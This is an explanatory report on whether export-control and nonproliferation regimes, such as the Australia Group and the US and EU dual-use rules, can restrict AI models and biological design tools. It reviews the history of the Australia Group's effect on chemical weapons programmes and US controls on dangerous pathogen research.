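# Whether export controls and nonproliferation regimes can restrict AI tools that aid weapons design

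## What do export controls cover, and which AI tools are in question?

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before certain goods, software, information or help may go to a foreign country or person. One purpose of these laws is nonproliferation, which means keeping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from states and groups that do not have them. Much of what a weapons programme needs also has ordinary uses. A fermenter, for example, can be used to make vaccines or biological weapons. Such goods, software and technology are called dual-use items, and nonproliferation licensing deals largely with them.

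Some AI systems can now help with the scientific work behind such weapons. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each disclosed that their advanced models showed biological expertise that often exceeded that of human experts. The three lawyers thought the models had probably not yet acquired the skills critical to making a weapon, but might soon. Governments designed their controls for shipments, blueprints and visiting engineers, and the same rules may not fit software that answers questions or proposes molecules.

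### Treaties, supplier groups and national laws

The rules come in three layers, and they differ in whom they bind.

Treaties between states are the top layer of control. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons outright. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits every other party to forgo nuclear weapons. The treaties also restrict transfers. Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, forbids states to pass on agents or materials for purposes contrary to the treaty, while Article X requires them to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, also requires every state to set up domestic controls over the materials, equipment and technology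 that go into these weapons. These documents do not specify which laboratory instruments need a licence.

Four informal groups of supplier states provide that detail. The Australia Group deals with chemical and biological weapons, the Nuclear Suppliers Group with nuclear materials and equipment, and the Missile Technology Control Regime with missiles. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods and technologies. The Australia Group matters most here. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) counts 42 states and the European Union as participants and describes five common lists. Three cover chemical precursors, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The other two cover chemical and biological equipment and the related technology and software. The group's secretariat describes it as an informal arrangement with "no legally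 binding obligations for participants", so the lists take effect only where a government implements them through its own law.

Only that third layer binds exporters. The United States has two sets of regulations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. The ITAR are much stricter. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the EAR let exporters send certain biological technologies to Australia Group countries without a licence, whereas the ITAR require authorisation for virtually every export of controlled technical information to a foreign person. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom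 and Australia, but these don't cover information about biological agents.

The main instrument in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which applies in all member states, although national authorities decide on licences. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, names researchers among those who can count as exporters.

National export controls are separate from treaties and supplier groups, so a government can restrict an AI system without waiting for either. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026, out of concern about cyberattacks, and lifted them about two weeks later. Changing the Australia Group's lists, by contrast, requires every participant's consent and then a change in each participant's law.

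### What needs a licence, and when

Export laws cover four kinds of thing: goods, software, technology and assistance. Goods and software have roughly their everyday meaning. "Technology" does not. In export law it means the information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so a company's confidential production method for a listed toxin would qualify and a textbook account of how toxins work would not. (Published information and basic research generally fall outside the controls, under exclusions that each legal system words differently.)

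Assistance is the broadest of the four. The European Union regulation defines it as any technical service, such as instruction, advice, training or the "transmission of working knowledge or skills", including by electronic means. The EAR forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide, without authorisation, a service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. Under the ITAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces, performing a defence service for a foreign person is an export, even if both people are in the United States. These provisions matter here because a chatbot's answer resembles advice more than a product. A court or licensing officer may not treat it as advice, however, since the drafters had human advisers in mind.

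An export may need a licence for either of two reasons. The more familiar is that the item is on a control list, a published catalogue that defines items by name or by technical parameters. If an item matches an entry, the exporter must check whether exports to the destination require a licence, however innocent the buyer. Exports that require a licence can still be approved, and according to the Australia Group's secretariat, governments refuse them only where they have a particular concern that the buyer will divert the item to a weapons programme.

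The other trigger is the catch-all control, which covers unlisted items when the exporter knows, or the government warns, that they may serve a weapons programme. A pump that would otherwise need no licence needs one if the seller knows it is going to a chemical weapons plant. The European and American versions differ in what happens when the exporter knows of the weapons use. Under Article 4 of the EU regulation, an item needs a licence as soon as the authorities warn the exporter. An exporter who learns of the weapons use independently must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also pass laws that require a licence when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion.

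In the United States, BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires exporters to get a licence if they know an item will be used to design, develop or produce chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS can also impose the requirement by notice when it sees an unacceptable risk, but the lack of a notice does not excuse an exporter from complying. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS refuses the licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to the weapons work.

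That catch-all rule includes the word "design", as does the EU's definition of dual-use items, so it seems to cover AI design tools. But the rule depends on knowledge of a particular use, and a company that answers questions from millions of strangers seldom knows what any one of them intends. In practice, the catch-all would probably depend on officials sending a notice.

Export controls can apply even when nothing physical crosses a border. Lawyers call the transfer of controlled know-how or software by speech, email, download or teaching an intangible technology transfer. For example, an engineer in Lyon who emails the production drawings of a listed valve to a customer in Brazil has exported technology, as she would have if she had described the drawings over the telephone. The EU regulation also treats making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union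 as an export, which includes putting a file on a server for them to download.

US law goes further by also controlling deemed exports, in which nothing leaves the country. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which legally counts as an export to Canada. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers visual inspection as well as oral and written exchanges, so letting the Canadian read a document has the same effect. The ITAR are again stricter, because they count every country in which the person has ever held citizenship. The closest EU equivalent is the regulation's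 rules on assistance, which cover help that a European gives to a foreign resident who is temporarily in the Union.

The deemed-export rule already complicates work at AI companies. Many of the specialists who test models for dangerous biological knowledge are foreign nationals, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that showing them the test results may require a licence, which can take a month or more. OpenAI raised the same complaint with the White House in October 2025. So existing law can cover information that an AI model produces, at least when one person gives it to another. It is much less clear whether the law applies when the model delivers the information directly.

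### The AI tools at issue

"AI" is too broad a term for a licensing rule. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes large language models from biological design tools. Its account of what the models could do is out of date, but the distinction remains useful because the two kinds of system still do different jobs.

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly from text and responds in text. It can explain a scientific subject, combine material from many sources, adapt it for a beginner, point out a factor the user did not know to ask about, and help work out why an experiment failed. Sandbrink was concerned that these abilities would give more people access to existing knowledge. The models are also general-purpose. The same system that helps a student with homework may be able to discuss pathogens, nerve agents or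 reactor physics, so its developer cannot describe it to a licensing officer as a biology product.

Biological design tools are more specialised. Developers train them on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. Examples include the protein-design models RFdiffusion and ProGen2. Sandbrink worried less that these tools would help beginners than that they might extend what capable groups could do. When he wrote, the tools could design only proteins with relatively simple, single functions. He also saw a problem for control lists that identify agents by species, because the lists cover known organisms and the tools are meant to produce something new.

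Models that generate chemical structures do a similar job for small molecules. Pharmaceutical researchers use them to propose candidate drugs. Sandbrink cites a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues in which a drug-discovery tool generated plausible new toxic chemicals. Such a model produces only a proposed structure, so someone still has to obtain the ingredients, make the compound and test whether it behaves as predicted. Export controls have long applied to some of those ingredients and to the equipment.

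The boundaries between these types are not fixed. Sandbrink expected language models to offer an easy way to operate specialised tools, and he thought that language models with extra training on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools. In that case, a rule that covered only specialised biological software could miss the most powerful tools.

How a tool reaches its users may matter as much to the law as what it does. Every AI model of these kinds depends on its weights, which Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* defines as the numerical parameters that help determine the model's outputs in response to inputs. Weights are a file that people can copy like any other. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file, so anyone can download it and run the model on their own machine. With hosted access, the file stays on the provider's servers,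 and users only send questions and receive answers over the network.

Some language model developers publish their models' weights. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their leading models in the United States and sell access to the models worldwide through the cloud, as *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes. Developers of biological design tools have often released them openly, and Sandbrink found this practice in both academia and industry. A drug company has commercial reasons to keep a chemical generator in-house, while a university group may publish one with its paper.

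In practice, open weights are harder for a government to restrict than weights a company keeps secret. Once the weights are published, the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Open weights may also be harder to restrict legally, because of the exclusion for published information. When BIS added certain advanced model weights to its control list in January 2025, it left out any model whose weights were already published. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective 19 November 2026 removed the January 2025 entry. Secret weights that a company sends to a data centre abroad are a simpler case, since sending a confidential file to a foreign destination is close to the classic intangible transfer.

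When a model is hosted, a government can regulate the provider, which can see and refuse requests, check who its customers are and cut them off. But it is uncertain whether hosted access involves an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that renting out computing capacity falls outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. That advice concerned computing power, and a model's answer is arguably different because it may itself contain controlled technology. The Commerce Department evidently believed in June 2026 that it could restrict hosted models, since it ordered Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including the company's own employees.

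Whether export controls can restrict these tools is therefore both a legal and a practical question. The legal question is whether any existing rule, or one that a government could realistically adopt, applies to the tool in its particular form. The practical question is whether applying the rule would deny anyone a capability that they could not get elsewhere, from a library, a rival model or a file they had already downloaded. The answers can differ. The June order plainly applied to Anthropic, which switched off the two models for all its customers. But the company said that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses, and if so, the order kept little from anyone determined to exploit them. Conversely, keeping the weights of a new and unusually capable design tool out of circulation might deny people a good deal, but an exclusion for published models would end the controls as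 soon as the developer released them.

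## How does the Australia Group work, and has it slowed weapons programmes?

The Australia Group has tried for four decades to keep supplies away from chemical and biological weapons programmes, and several of those programmes have since become known. It therefore provides better evidence than most regimes of what export controls can do.

### From the Iran-Iraq war to biological weapons

The Australia Group grew out of the Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988. Early in 1984, investigators sent to Iran by the United Nations Secretary-General confirmed that chemical weapons had been used there. That April, several governments began requiring licences to export chemicals used to make such weapons. The group's *Background Paper* says they did so because Iraq had violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, and because there was clear evidence that Iraq had obtained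 much of its material from the international chemical industry.

Accounts differ on how it emerged that the supplies came from several Western states. Brockmann credits the UN investigation. But a SIPRI fact sheet from the time, *Chemical Warfare in the Iraq-Iran War*, treated the UN team's finding as proof that chemical weapons had been used and described the sources of supply as still uncertain. Governments probably learned about the suppliers from other evidence as well.

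The first national controls did not match, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. In April 1985 Australia proposed that the governments concerned meet to harmonise their rules. Fifteen states and the European Commission met in Brussels that June.

For several years the rules covered only chemicals and only some destinations. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), Britain had required licences for three precursor chemicals (ingredients for chemical weapons) since 12 April 1984, but only for exports to Iran and Iraq. It did not add Libya and Syria until 31 July 1989. By then it had emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, and Brockmann credits this exposure with a significant tightening of controls.

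NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* describes how the group's controls expanded. In 1989 the group had a "warning list" of 50 dual-use chemicals, but only suggested that members control them. In 1991 members agreed to control exports of all 50 to anywhere in the world. That year they also extended the lists to production equipment and biological organisms, because evidence was growing that biological weapons programmes were also diverting civilian goods. Formal guidelines for judging exports followed at the 2002 plenary, whose documents the Acronym Institute published.

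### From licence application to denial notice

Australia has chaired the group throughout, with a small secretariat in its foreign ministry. The plenary meets once a year, usually in Paris, and takes every decision by consensus. More specialised meetings do much of the work. Licensing officials settle most changes to the five control lists in one of them, again by consensus. Customs officers and prosecutors compare cases in another, and a third deals with countries of concern and trends in illicit buying. Scientists and engineers assess new technologies in a technical experts' meeting, which began as an ad hoc group and is now permanent. (Participants have also discussed artificial intelligence, though the plenary statements of the Australia Group (2025) and the Australia Group (2026) mention only that it has benefits and risks.)

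Because the group decides by consensus, a single government can block a new entry. Critics blame this, and the group's meeting only once or twice a year, for slow decisions. The silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline, partly remedies the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) put into US law a batch of changes agreed partly in this way, including 24 more precursor chemicals. Brockmann judges that the Australia Group has agreed on list changes more consistently than any of the other supplier regimes.

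The lists determine which exports need a licence. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out how a government should decide whether to grant one. Each government makes its own decision, but under the guidelines it should refuse if it judges that the buyer intends the item for a weapons programme or for terrorism, or if there is a significant risk of diversion.

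The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) includes fermenters, the vessels in which manufacturers grow microorganisms or cells, if they hold 20 litres or more and can operate without spreading aerosols. Suppose that a trading company in a country outside the group orders a 300-litre model from a German manufacturer and says that it is for veterinary vaccines. The vessel exceeds the threshold, so the manufacturer has to apply for a licence even if it has no doubts about the customer.

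The licensing office then works through the factors in the guidelines. It looks for signs that the trading company has taken part in clandestine procurement, and considers whether a machine of this size suits the stated purpose. Because the buyer is an intermediary, the office will want a credible certificate that identifies the final user. It checks whether another government has refused this user, and whether the receiving country has effective export controls. It also has to address the risk of resale. The guidelines allow a government to satisfy itself that the buyer will not re-export the fermenter, or that the recipient's government would control any re-export, or to obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the machine on without its consent.

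If the answers are good, the office grants the licence. The licence also covers the minimum technical information the customer needs to install, operate and repair the machine.

Now suppose that the trading company can't say which laboratory will receive the fermenter. The office refuses the licence, and Germany sends the other participants a confidential denial notice. A few months later the same company asks an Italian manufacturer for a 250-litre fermenter with similar specifications. Under the group's no-undercut rule, Italy may not license an "essentially identical" sale without first consulting Germany, as long as the German refusal stands. Without such a rule, a careful government would hand business to its neighbours' exporters and have less reason to be careful next time.

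The rule is weaker than its name suggests. Italy has to consult Germany but can approve the sale without its agreement. The rule also applies only if both exports are for the same consignee, so officials must recognise the customer when it tries again.

A larger gap concerns unlisted goods. These include smaller fermenters, which the group's experts have proposed that governments alert industry to. The guidelines require every participant to have a catch-all control like the EU's, but the no-undercut rule does not cover refusals made under a catch-all. The guidelines only encourage participants to tell one another about those refusals. Controls on a new technology are therefore noticeably weaker until the group lists it, even if every participant has a catch-all that could apply.

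### How peptide synthesisers reached the list

The Australia Group's most recent well-documented listing, of automated peptide synthesisers, took about six years, or a little over two counting from the first proposal specific to the machine. Peptides are chains of amino acids. Long ones make up proteins, which include many of the toxins on the group's lists. Laboratories use the synthesisers mainly for research, including the search for new drugs.

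The United States started the process. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies essential to national security, and that November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named biotechnology as one of fourteen broad categories to examine. In September 2022, BIS asked for comments on peptide synthesisers. It argued that although people had been making peptides for over a century, automation was making it easier to produce toxins already subject to export controls.

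In comments summarised by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), one respondent thought that the machines could not make listed toxins, apart from one class of unusually short ones. BIS agreed that this was the current limit, since newer machines could produce chains of more than 100 amino acids but the average listed protein toxin has about 300. It still believed that existing machines could make enough of the short toxins to cause illness and death in a given population. Other respondents pointed out that people could make the same peptides by hand, and that most large-scale production was still manual.

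The most common objection was that if only the United States controlled automated peptide synthesizers, customers would buy them in Europe. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024) reports that companies expected the controls to damage American technological leadership while doing little to limit biological weapons. BIS replied that it would seek agreement with its partners but reserved the right to act alone.

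In April 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed wording for a control on automated machines that could make chains of more than 75 amino acids and produce 100 milligrams at 75 per cent purity or better in one run. Nobody commented on the proposal. The Australia Group reached consensus on a control at its plenary in June 2024, and the bureau's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) wrote it into US rules on 23 December.

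The final entry drops the 2023 proposal's tests for chain length and purity and instead uses the quantity of peptide a machine can make. It covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make one millimole (a fixed number of molecules) or more when fitted with the largest reaction vessels they can take. The new test is a cruder proxy for danger, but it should be easier to apply, because an exporter can read a machine's capacity from its specification, whereas the purity of the product depends partly on who is operating the machine.

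BIS expected about 40 licence applications a year, 16 of them from small businesses, and estimated that each form would take about half an hour to complete. The paperwork burden is small, though these figures leave out the time customers spend waiting for an answer.

This listing was easier than it might have been because the item was a physical machine with measurable properties, the main competing suppliers were in countries that belonged to the group, and few exports were expected. Brockmann notes that new technologies are hard to list when the characteristics that might define them are still changing. Governments may also hesitate because they want to support scientific cooperation or fear losing business. In the meantime, many prefer to rely on catch-all controls and contact with the companies.

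### What happened to the weapons programmes

The Australia Group concedes in its background paper that nobody can establish the effect of the controls "in an absolute manner", but claims that they raised the cost of acquiring chemical weapons. It says that some sources became unavailable, some supply routes changed, and some states had to use less efficient methods of production, while others may have lost interest because of the expense. The group was judging its own work, and the paper names none of these states. For biological weapons, the group says only that participants hoped for similar results.

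Individual programmes provide a partial check.

Controls came too late to stop Iraq's chemical weapons programme from starting. The Wilson Center traces it to the early 1970s, and says that Egyptian scientists helped the Iraqis in the early 1980s and that many Iraqi specialists had trained at a chemical warfare academy in Moscow. Equipment and precursors were easy to buy abroad. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, identifies two Dutch companies as major suppliers of chemicals. The Dutch government did not require licences until 1984, after a long struggle between its foreign and economics ministries. West German firms sold parts, and the Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra* describes one that was apparently set up to offer countries such as Iraq construction and training contracts as well.

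So Iraq already had foreign help, plant and suppliers when licensing began. The effect of licensing after that is harder to see, though investigators did stop some shipments to the region. In 1984 American diplomats warned the US Customs Service that Alcolac, a company in Maryland, was sending a mustard gas precursor to Iran through Jordan. Alcolac denied it and Customs dropped the matter. Years later, agents watching the company tracked a 120-ton shipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Got Water, Not Nerve Gas Ingredient* reported that Iran received water instead of the chemical.

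Other shipments got through. According to Time, Alcolac agreed to plead guilty after agents accused it of illegally shipping hundreds of tons of the precursor, which prosecutors believed had reached Iraq and Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient* described the alleged use of false export declarations and sham companies. One of the accused, Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, acted as a middleman for Iraq.

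Smuggling was only part of the problem, since governments also approved sensitive exports. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analysed the US Commerce Department's list of licences for Iraq from 1985 to 1990 and found that the department had approved more than $1.5 billion of sensitive goods. This is good evidence that a licensing system restricts little if officials are inclined to grant licences, but weak evidence about the Australia Group's lists, because most of the goods were relevant to nuclear weapons or missiles.

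Iraq still killed Kurdish civilians with poison gas in 1988, four years after the first controls. The controls may have slowed its programme and made it more expensive, but they did not stop Iraq from using chemical weapons in the war. Its failure to rebuild the programme after 1991 looks more like success, but the Australia Group deserves little of the credit, because by then Iraq had lost a war, UN inspectors were destroying its stocks, and sanctions had cut off most of its trade.

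Western suppliers helped provide an entire chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya. Controls that dealt mainly with precursor chemicals were badly suited to preventing this. The Los Angeles Times' *German Curbs Unlikely to Halt Toxic Weapons* reported that West Germany controlled only half a dozen precursors, and that equipment makers often sold to international brokers without a clear idea of the final use. An exporter could also just declare that a customer was reputable.

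The group responded by controlling equipment, and under its present guidelines governments should not let the sale of a whole plant defeat the purpose of the lists. These changes presumably made later purchases harder. Libya renounced chemical weapons in 2003 and then declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a small stock for a state that had wanted an industrial plant. The tighter controls may have helped keep the stock small, but foreign governments had also put Libya under intense pressure over Rabta, and UN sanctions followed in 1992 for unrelated reasons. The case is therefore stronger evidence that exposure led to better rules than that those rules limited Libya's programme.

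Syria kept its chemical weapons programme going by changing suppliers. The Week's *How Western companies sneakily sold chemical weapons components to Syria and Iraq* reports that Syria established the programme with Soviet military assistance, bought from British and German companies in the 1980s and 1990s, and turned to countries such as Iran, India and North Korea when Western restrictions tightened. This is a journalistic account and doesn't give quantities, but it is consistent with the fact that Britain did not require licences to export the relevant precursors to Syria until 1989.

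If the account is right, the controls denied Syria some Western goods, but it still built a chemical arsenal. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and ingredients. That declaration was incomplete. In its 2026 statement, the Australia Group welcomed a report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, on a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment. Without the controls, Syria might have built the arsenal sooner or more cheaply, but there is no good estimate of the difference.

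Iran's purchases followed a similar course. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts* lists entities in China, India and Russia among the primary suppliers of precursors and expertise. Most of this information comes from US sanctions cases since the late 1990s, so it reflects which suppliers the US chose to pursue. Even so, both countries shifted away from Western sellers, as one would expect if the controls worked only in the group's member countries. India joined the group in 2018.

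Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious movement that killed more than a dozen people by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, bought much of what it needed inside Japan through companies it controlled. Japan had belonged to the Australia Group since 1985, but export licences are required only for goods leaving the country, so the controls did not apply to those purchases. This was not a failure of the controls like the one over Rabta. Aum's weapons fell short of its ambitions mainly because its skills were limited. For groups of this kind, rules on domestic sales matter more than the Australia Group's lists, unless the group needs something made only abroad.

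### Why the effect is so hard to measure

All four cases involve people who obtained at least some chemical weapons, which biases the sample. A government that looked at the cost of a programme in 1992 and decided against it may have left no plant, no trial and no record. The background paper claims that controls may have discouraged governments in this way, which would be the group's greatest success but also the hardest for outsiders to verify.

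Studies of smuggling have the same difficulty. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, used court documents and interviews with people involved in the investigations to reconstruct the dealings of Van Anraat and of Peter Walaschek, a German middleman who arranged shipments to Iran. His account is much more detailed than the press reports of the 1980s. He found that trafficking had continued despite significant improvements in export controls, and that its methods had not changed fundamentally. But both men attracted prosecutors' attention, and a study of such cases misses dealers who gave up when licensing began or were never caught. It can show that some dealers evaded the controls, but not what proportion of the trade the controls stopped.

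Basic figures are often missing too. When a member of Parliament asked in 1989 how much of certain precursors Britain had exported since 1979, and to whom, the minister replied that no statistics were available. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors gained access to Iraqi records, which might have shown how purchases changed once controls began. The Week reports that the UN did not publicise who had sold what, to avoid embarrassing leading governments. Denial notices would also help because they record attempted purchases that a government refused, but the group keeps them secret. Even a complete set would not show whether each buyer gave up or found another seller.

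Controls changed where states bought their supplies and probably made the purchases slower and more expensive, but there is little sign that they stopped any government willing to keep paying. Any delay may still have been valuable, because it would have given other governments more time to discover a programme or negotiate. Even these effects are uncertain for biological weapons, because almost all of the procurement record above concerns chemicals.

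### Is the group a suppliers' cartel?

States outside the group have complained for decades that a self-selected club of suppliers restricts what everyone else can buy. When governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that its Article XI, on economic and technological development, would rule out such barriers to the chemical trade. The dispute moved to the Biological Weapons Convention after the group extended its lists in 1991. Brockmann adds that the group's confidential discussions encouraged others to see it as a secret and exclusive cartel.

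The complaint still has wide support. The UN General Assembly adopted three Chinese resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many governments understood them as criticism of the supplier regimes. No participant in the Australia Group voted in favour, though India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, then the only outside state to have formally pledged to follow the group's rules, supported all three. Brockmann thinks the resolutions also attracted votes from states with other grievances, such as sanctions and particular licensing decisions, and that they reflect the rivalry between China and the United States.

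The participants reply that licensing is not a ban, and that it enables trade in goods companies would otherwise hesitate to sell. A licensed firm runs less risk of unknowingly supplying a weapons programme and facing severe penalties. The Australia Group also maintains that its measures have a minimal effect on total trade in chemicals, biological agents and dual-use equipment. Participants argue that both weapons conventions oblige them not to assist weapons programmes, and that they meet this obligation through licensing.

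Much of this is persuasive. The peptide synthesiser rule is expected to lead to 40 applications a year, which suggests that a single entry can be a small burden. Many states outside the group have also copied its lists into their own laws, and Albania and Montenegro both pledged in 2025 to follow its rules. Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every state to have some kind of export controls, so these states' choice was not entirely free, but the resolution does not require them to use the group's lists.

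However, total trade is the wrong measure for part of the complaint, because a refused fermenter does not show up in world trade figures but may be a serious loss to the laboratory that ordered it. Judging whether the group hinders peaceful work would require knowing how many of the buyers it turned away had legitimate purposes. Participants could answer that best, but they do not publish their denials.

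## How have governments restricted dangerous biological research and its publication?

The Australia Group's licences apply when goods or know-how cross a border. Governments have also restricted dangerous biology at home by controlling who may possess certain pathogens, which experiments scientists may do and, occasionally, what they may publish. Publication controls are the closest precedent for restricting an AI model, because a model supplies information rather than pathogens. They have also been the least successful of the three, and the history of controls on possession and experiments helps to explain why.

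### Who may keep a dangerous pathogen

The United States controls possession of certain pathogens and toxins through its select agent rules, which apply to a government list of those that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. According to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Congress ordered the first list in 1996 because it was worried about how easily people could obtain disease-causing agents. The 1996 law also required procedures for transferring the agents and training for people who worked with them.

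In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with the USA PATRIOT Act, which restricted who could access such agents. A second law, in June 2002, added background checks on the people registered to possess them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

Every laboratory that possesses, uses or transfers a listed agent must now register with the federal government. Anyone who will have access must first pass a background check, and the law bars some people outright, including those with serious criminal records. A university that lets a new researcher into the laboratory before the government clears her risks losing its registration. Inspectors may visit without warning and examine the laboratory's records. The rules also cover certain genetic material, such as nucleic acids that can produce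 an infectious form of a listed virus.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined whether these laws had damaged research. They compared the scientific literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after the laws took effect. They counted the papers published each year, their authors and the newcomers to the field, and used joint authorship to identify collaborating organisations. By these measures, the field grew after 2002 and more organisations collaborated.

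But research output per dollar fell sharply. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that each million dollars of funding yielded an average of 17 papers on anthrax before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. *Pathogen Security*, by scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that Ebola research fell from 14 papers per million dollars to 6, and research on a comparison microbe from 26 to 17. If output had fallen only by the same proportion as it did for the comparison microbe, each million dollars would have yielded about 11 papers for anthrax research and about 9 for Ebola research after 2002.

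The rules probably do not explain the whole difference. Anthrax and Ebola came under the same laws, yet papers per dollar fell by more than 80 per cent for anthrax and by less than 60 per cent for Ebola. One likely reason is that the 2001 letters contained anthrax, so money may have entered that field faster than scientists could turn it into papers. Some of the money would also have paid for secure buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. The CDC scientists caution against attributing the rise in cost to the rules alone. Their agency helps run the programme, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the difference between anthrax and Ebola supports it.

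The evidence of delay is more direct. Researchers told The Scientist that they could wait months for laboratory access or samples. Berger (2018) lists other losses that a count of papers could miss, including abandoned projects, lost chances to train young scientists, and institutions that stop working on select agents. These losses also matter for security, since some of the research is meant to produce vaccines and treatments.

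The rules have not prevented serious lapses. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015) lists three that came to light at US federal laboratories in summer 2014: an accidental shipment of live anthrax, the discovery of forgotten live smallpox samples, and a shipment of a dangerous influenza strain. Vetting cannot stop an authorised worker from making a mistake, and registration does not cover samples nobody remembers. But the government could at least identify the laboratories responsible and change how they worked.

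### Which experiments the government will fund

A registered laboratory with vetted staff can still do an experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous. In 2004 the US National Research Council identified seven types of experiment that could be particularly useful for making weapons, such as those that make a pathogen spread more easily or make a vaccine ineffective. American officials later adopted a similar list of what they called "dual-use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm.

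A 2012 US policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded for risks of misuse, and a 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions duties of their own. In October 2014, after laboratory accidents that summer, the White House suspended new grants for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new properties, on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Guidance issued in 2017 called for officials to review individual projects that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. A 2024 policy, with an effective date of 6 May 2025, combined oversight of both kinds of research.

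President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told the White House science office to replace the policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, which previous policies had not covered.

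The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It is dated 20 July, but the White House released it on 28 July. It supersedes the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 documents. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the earlier framework relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens, whereas the new one considers the possible consequences of the research.

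The policy forbids federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might lead to such an outcome, a new independent body must check that it falls outside the ban before an agency funds it. The policy also forbids funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern.

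Researchers must declare in writing whether their project falls into a restricted category, and their institutions must certify the declaration. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations of no risk each year. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and its eligibility for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, so an institution that lies could face a fraud claim.

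Much of this oversight system was not yet in place in early October 2026. The government had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, which then had until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), confirms that the projects NIH flagged under the executive order remain paused under the 2025 suspension. The suspension ends only when the agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Another passage of the policy allows agencies 180 days for their guidance, so the suspension could run into January 2027 even if every deadline is met.

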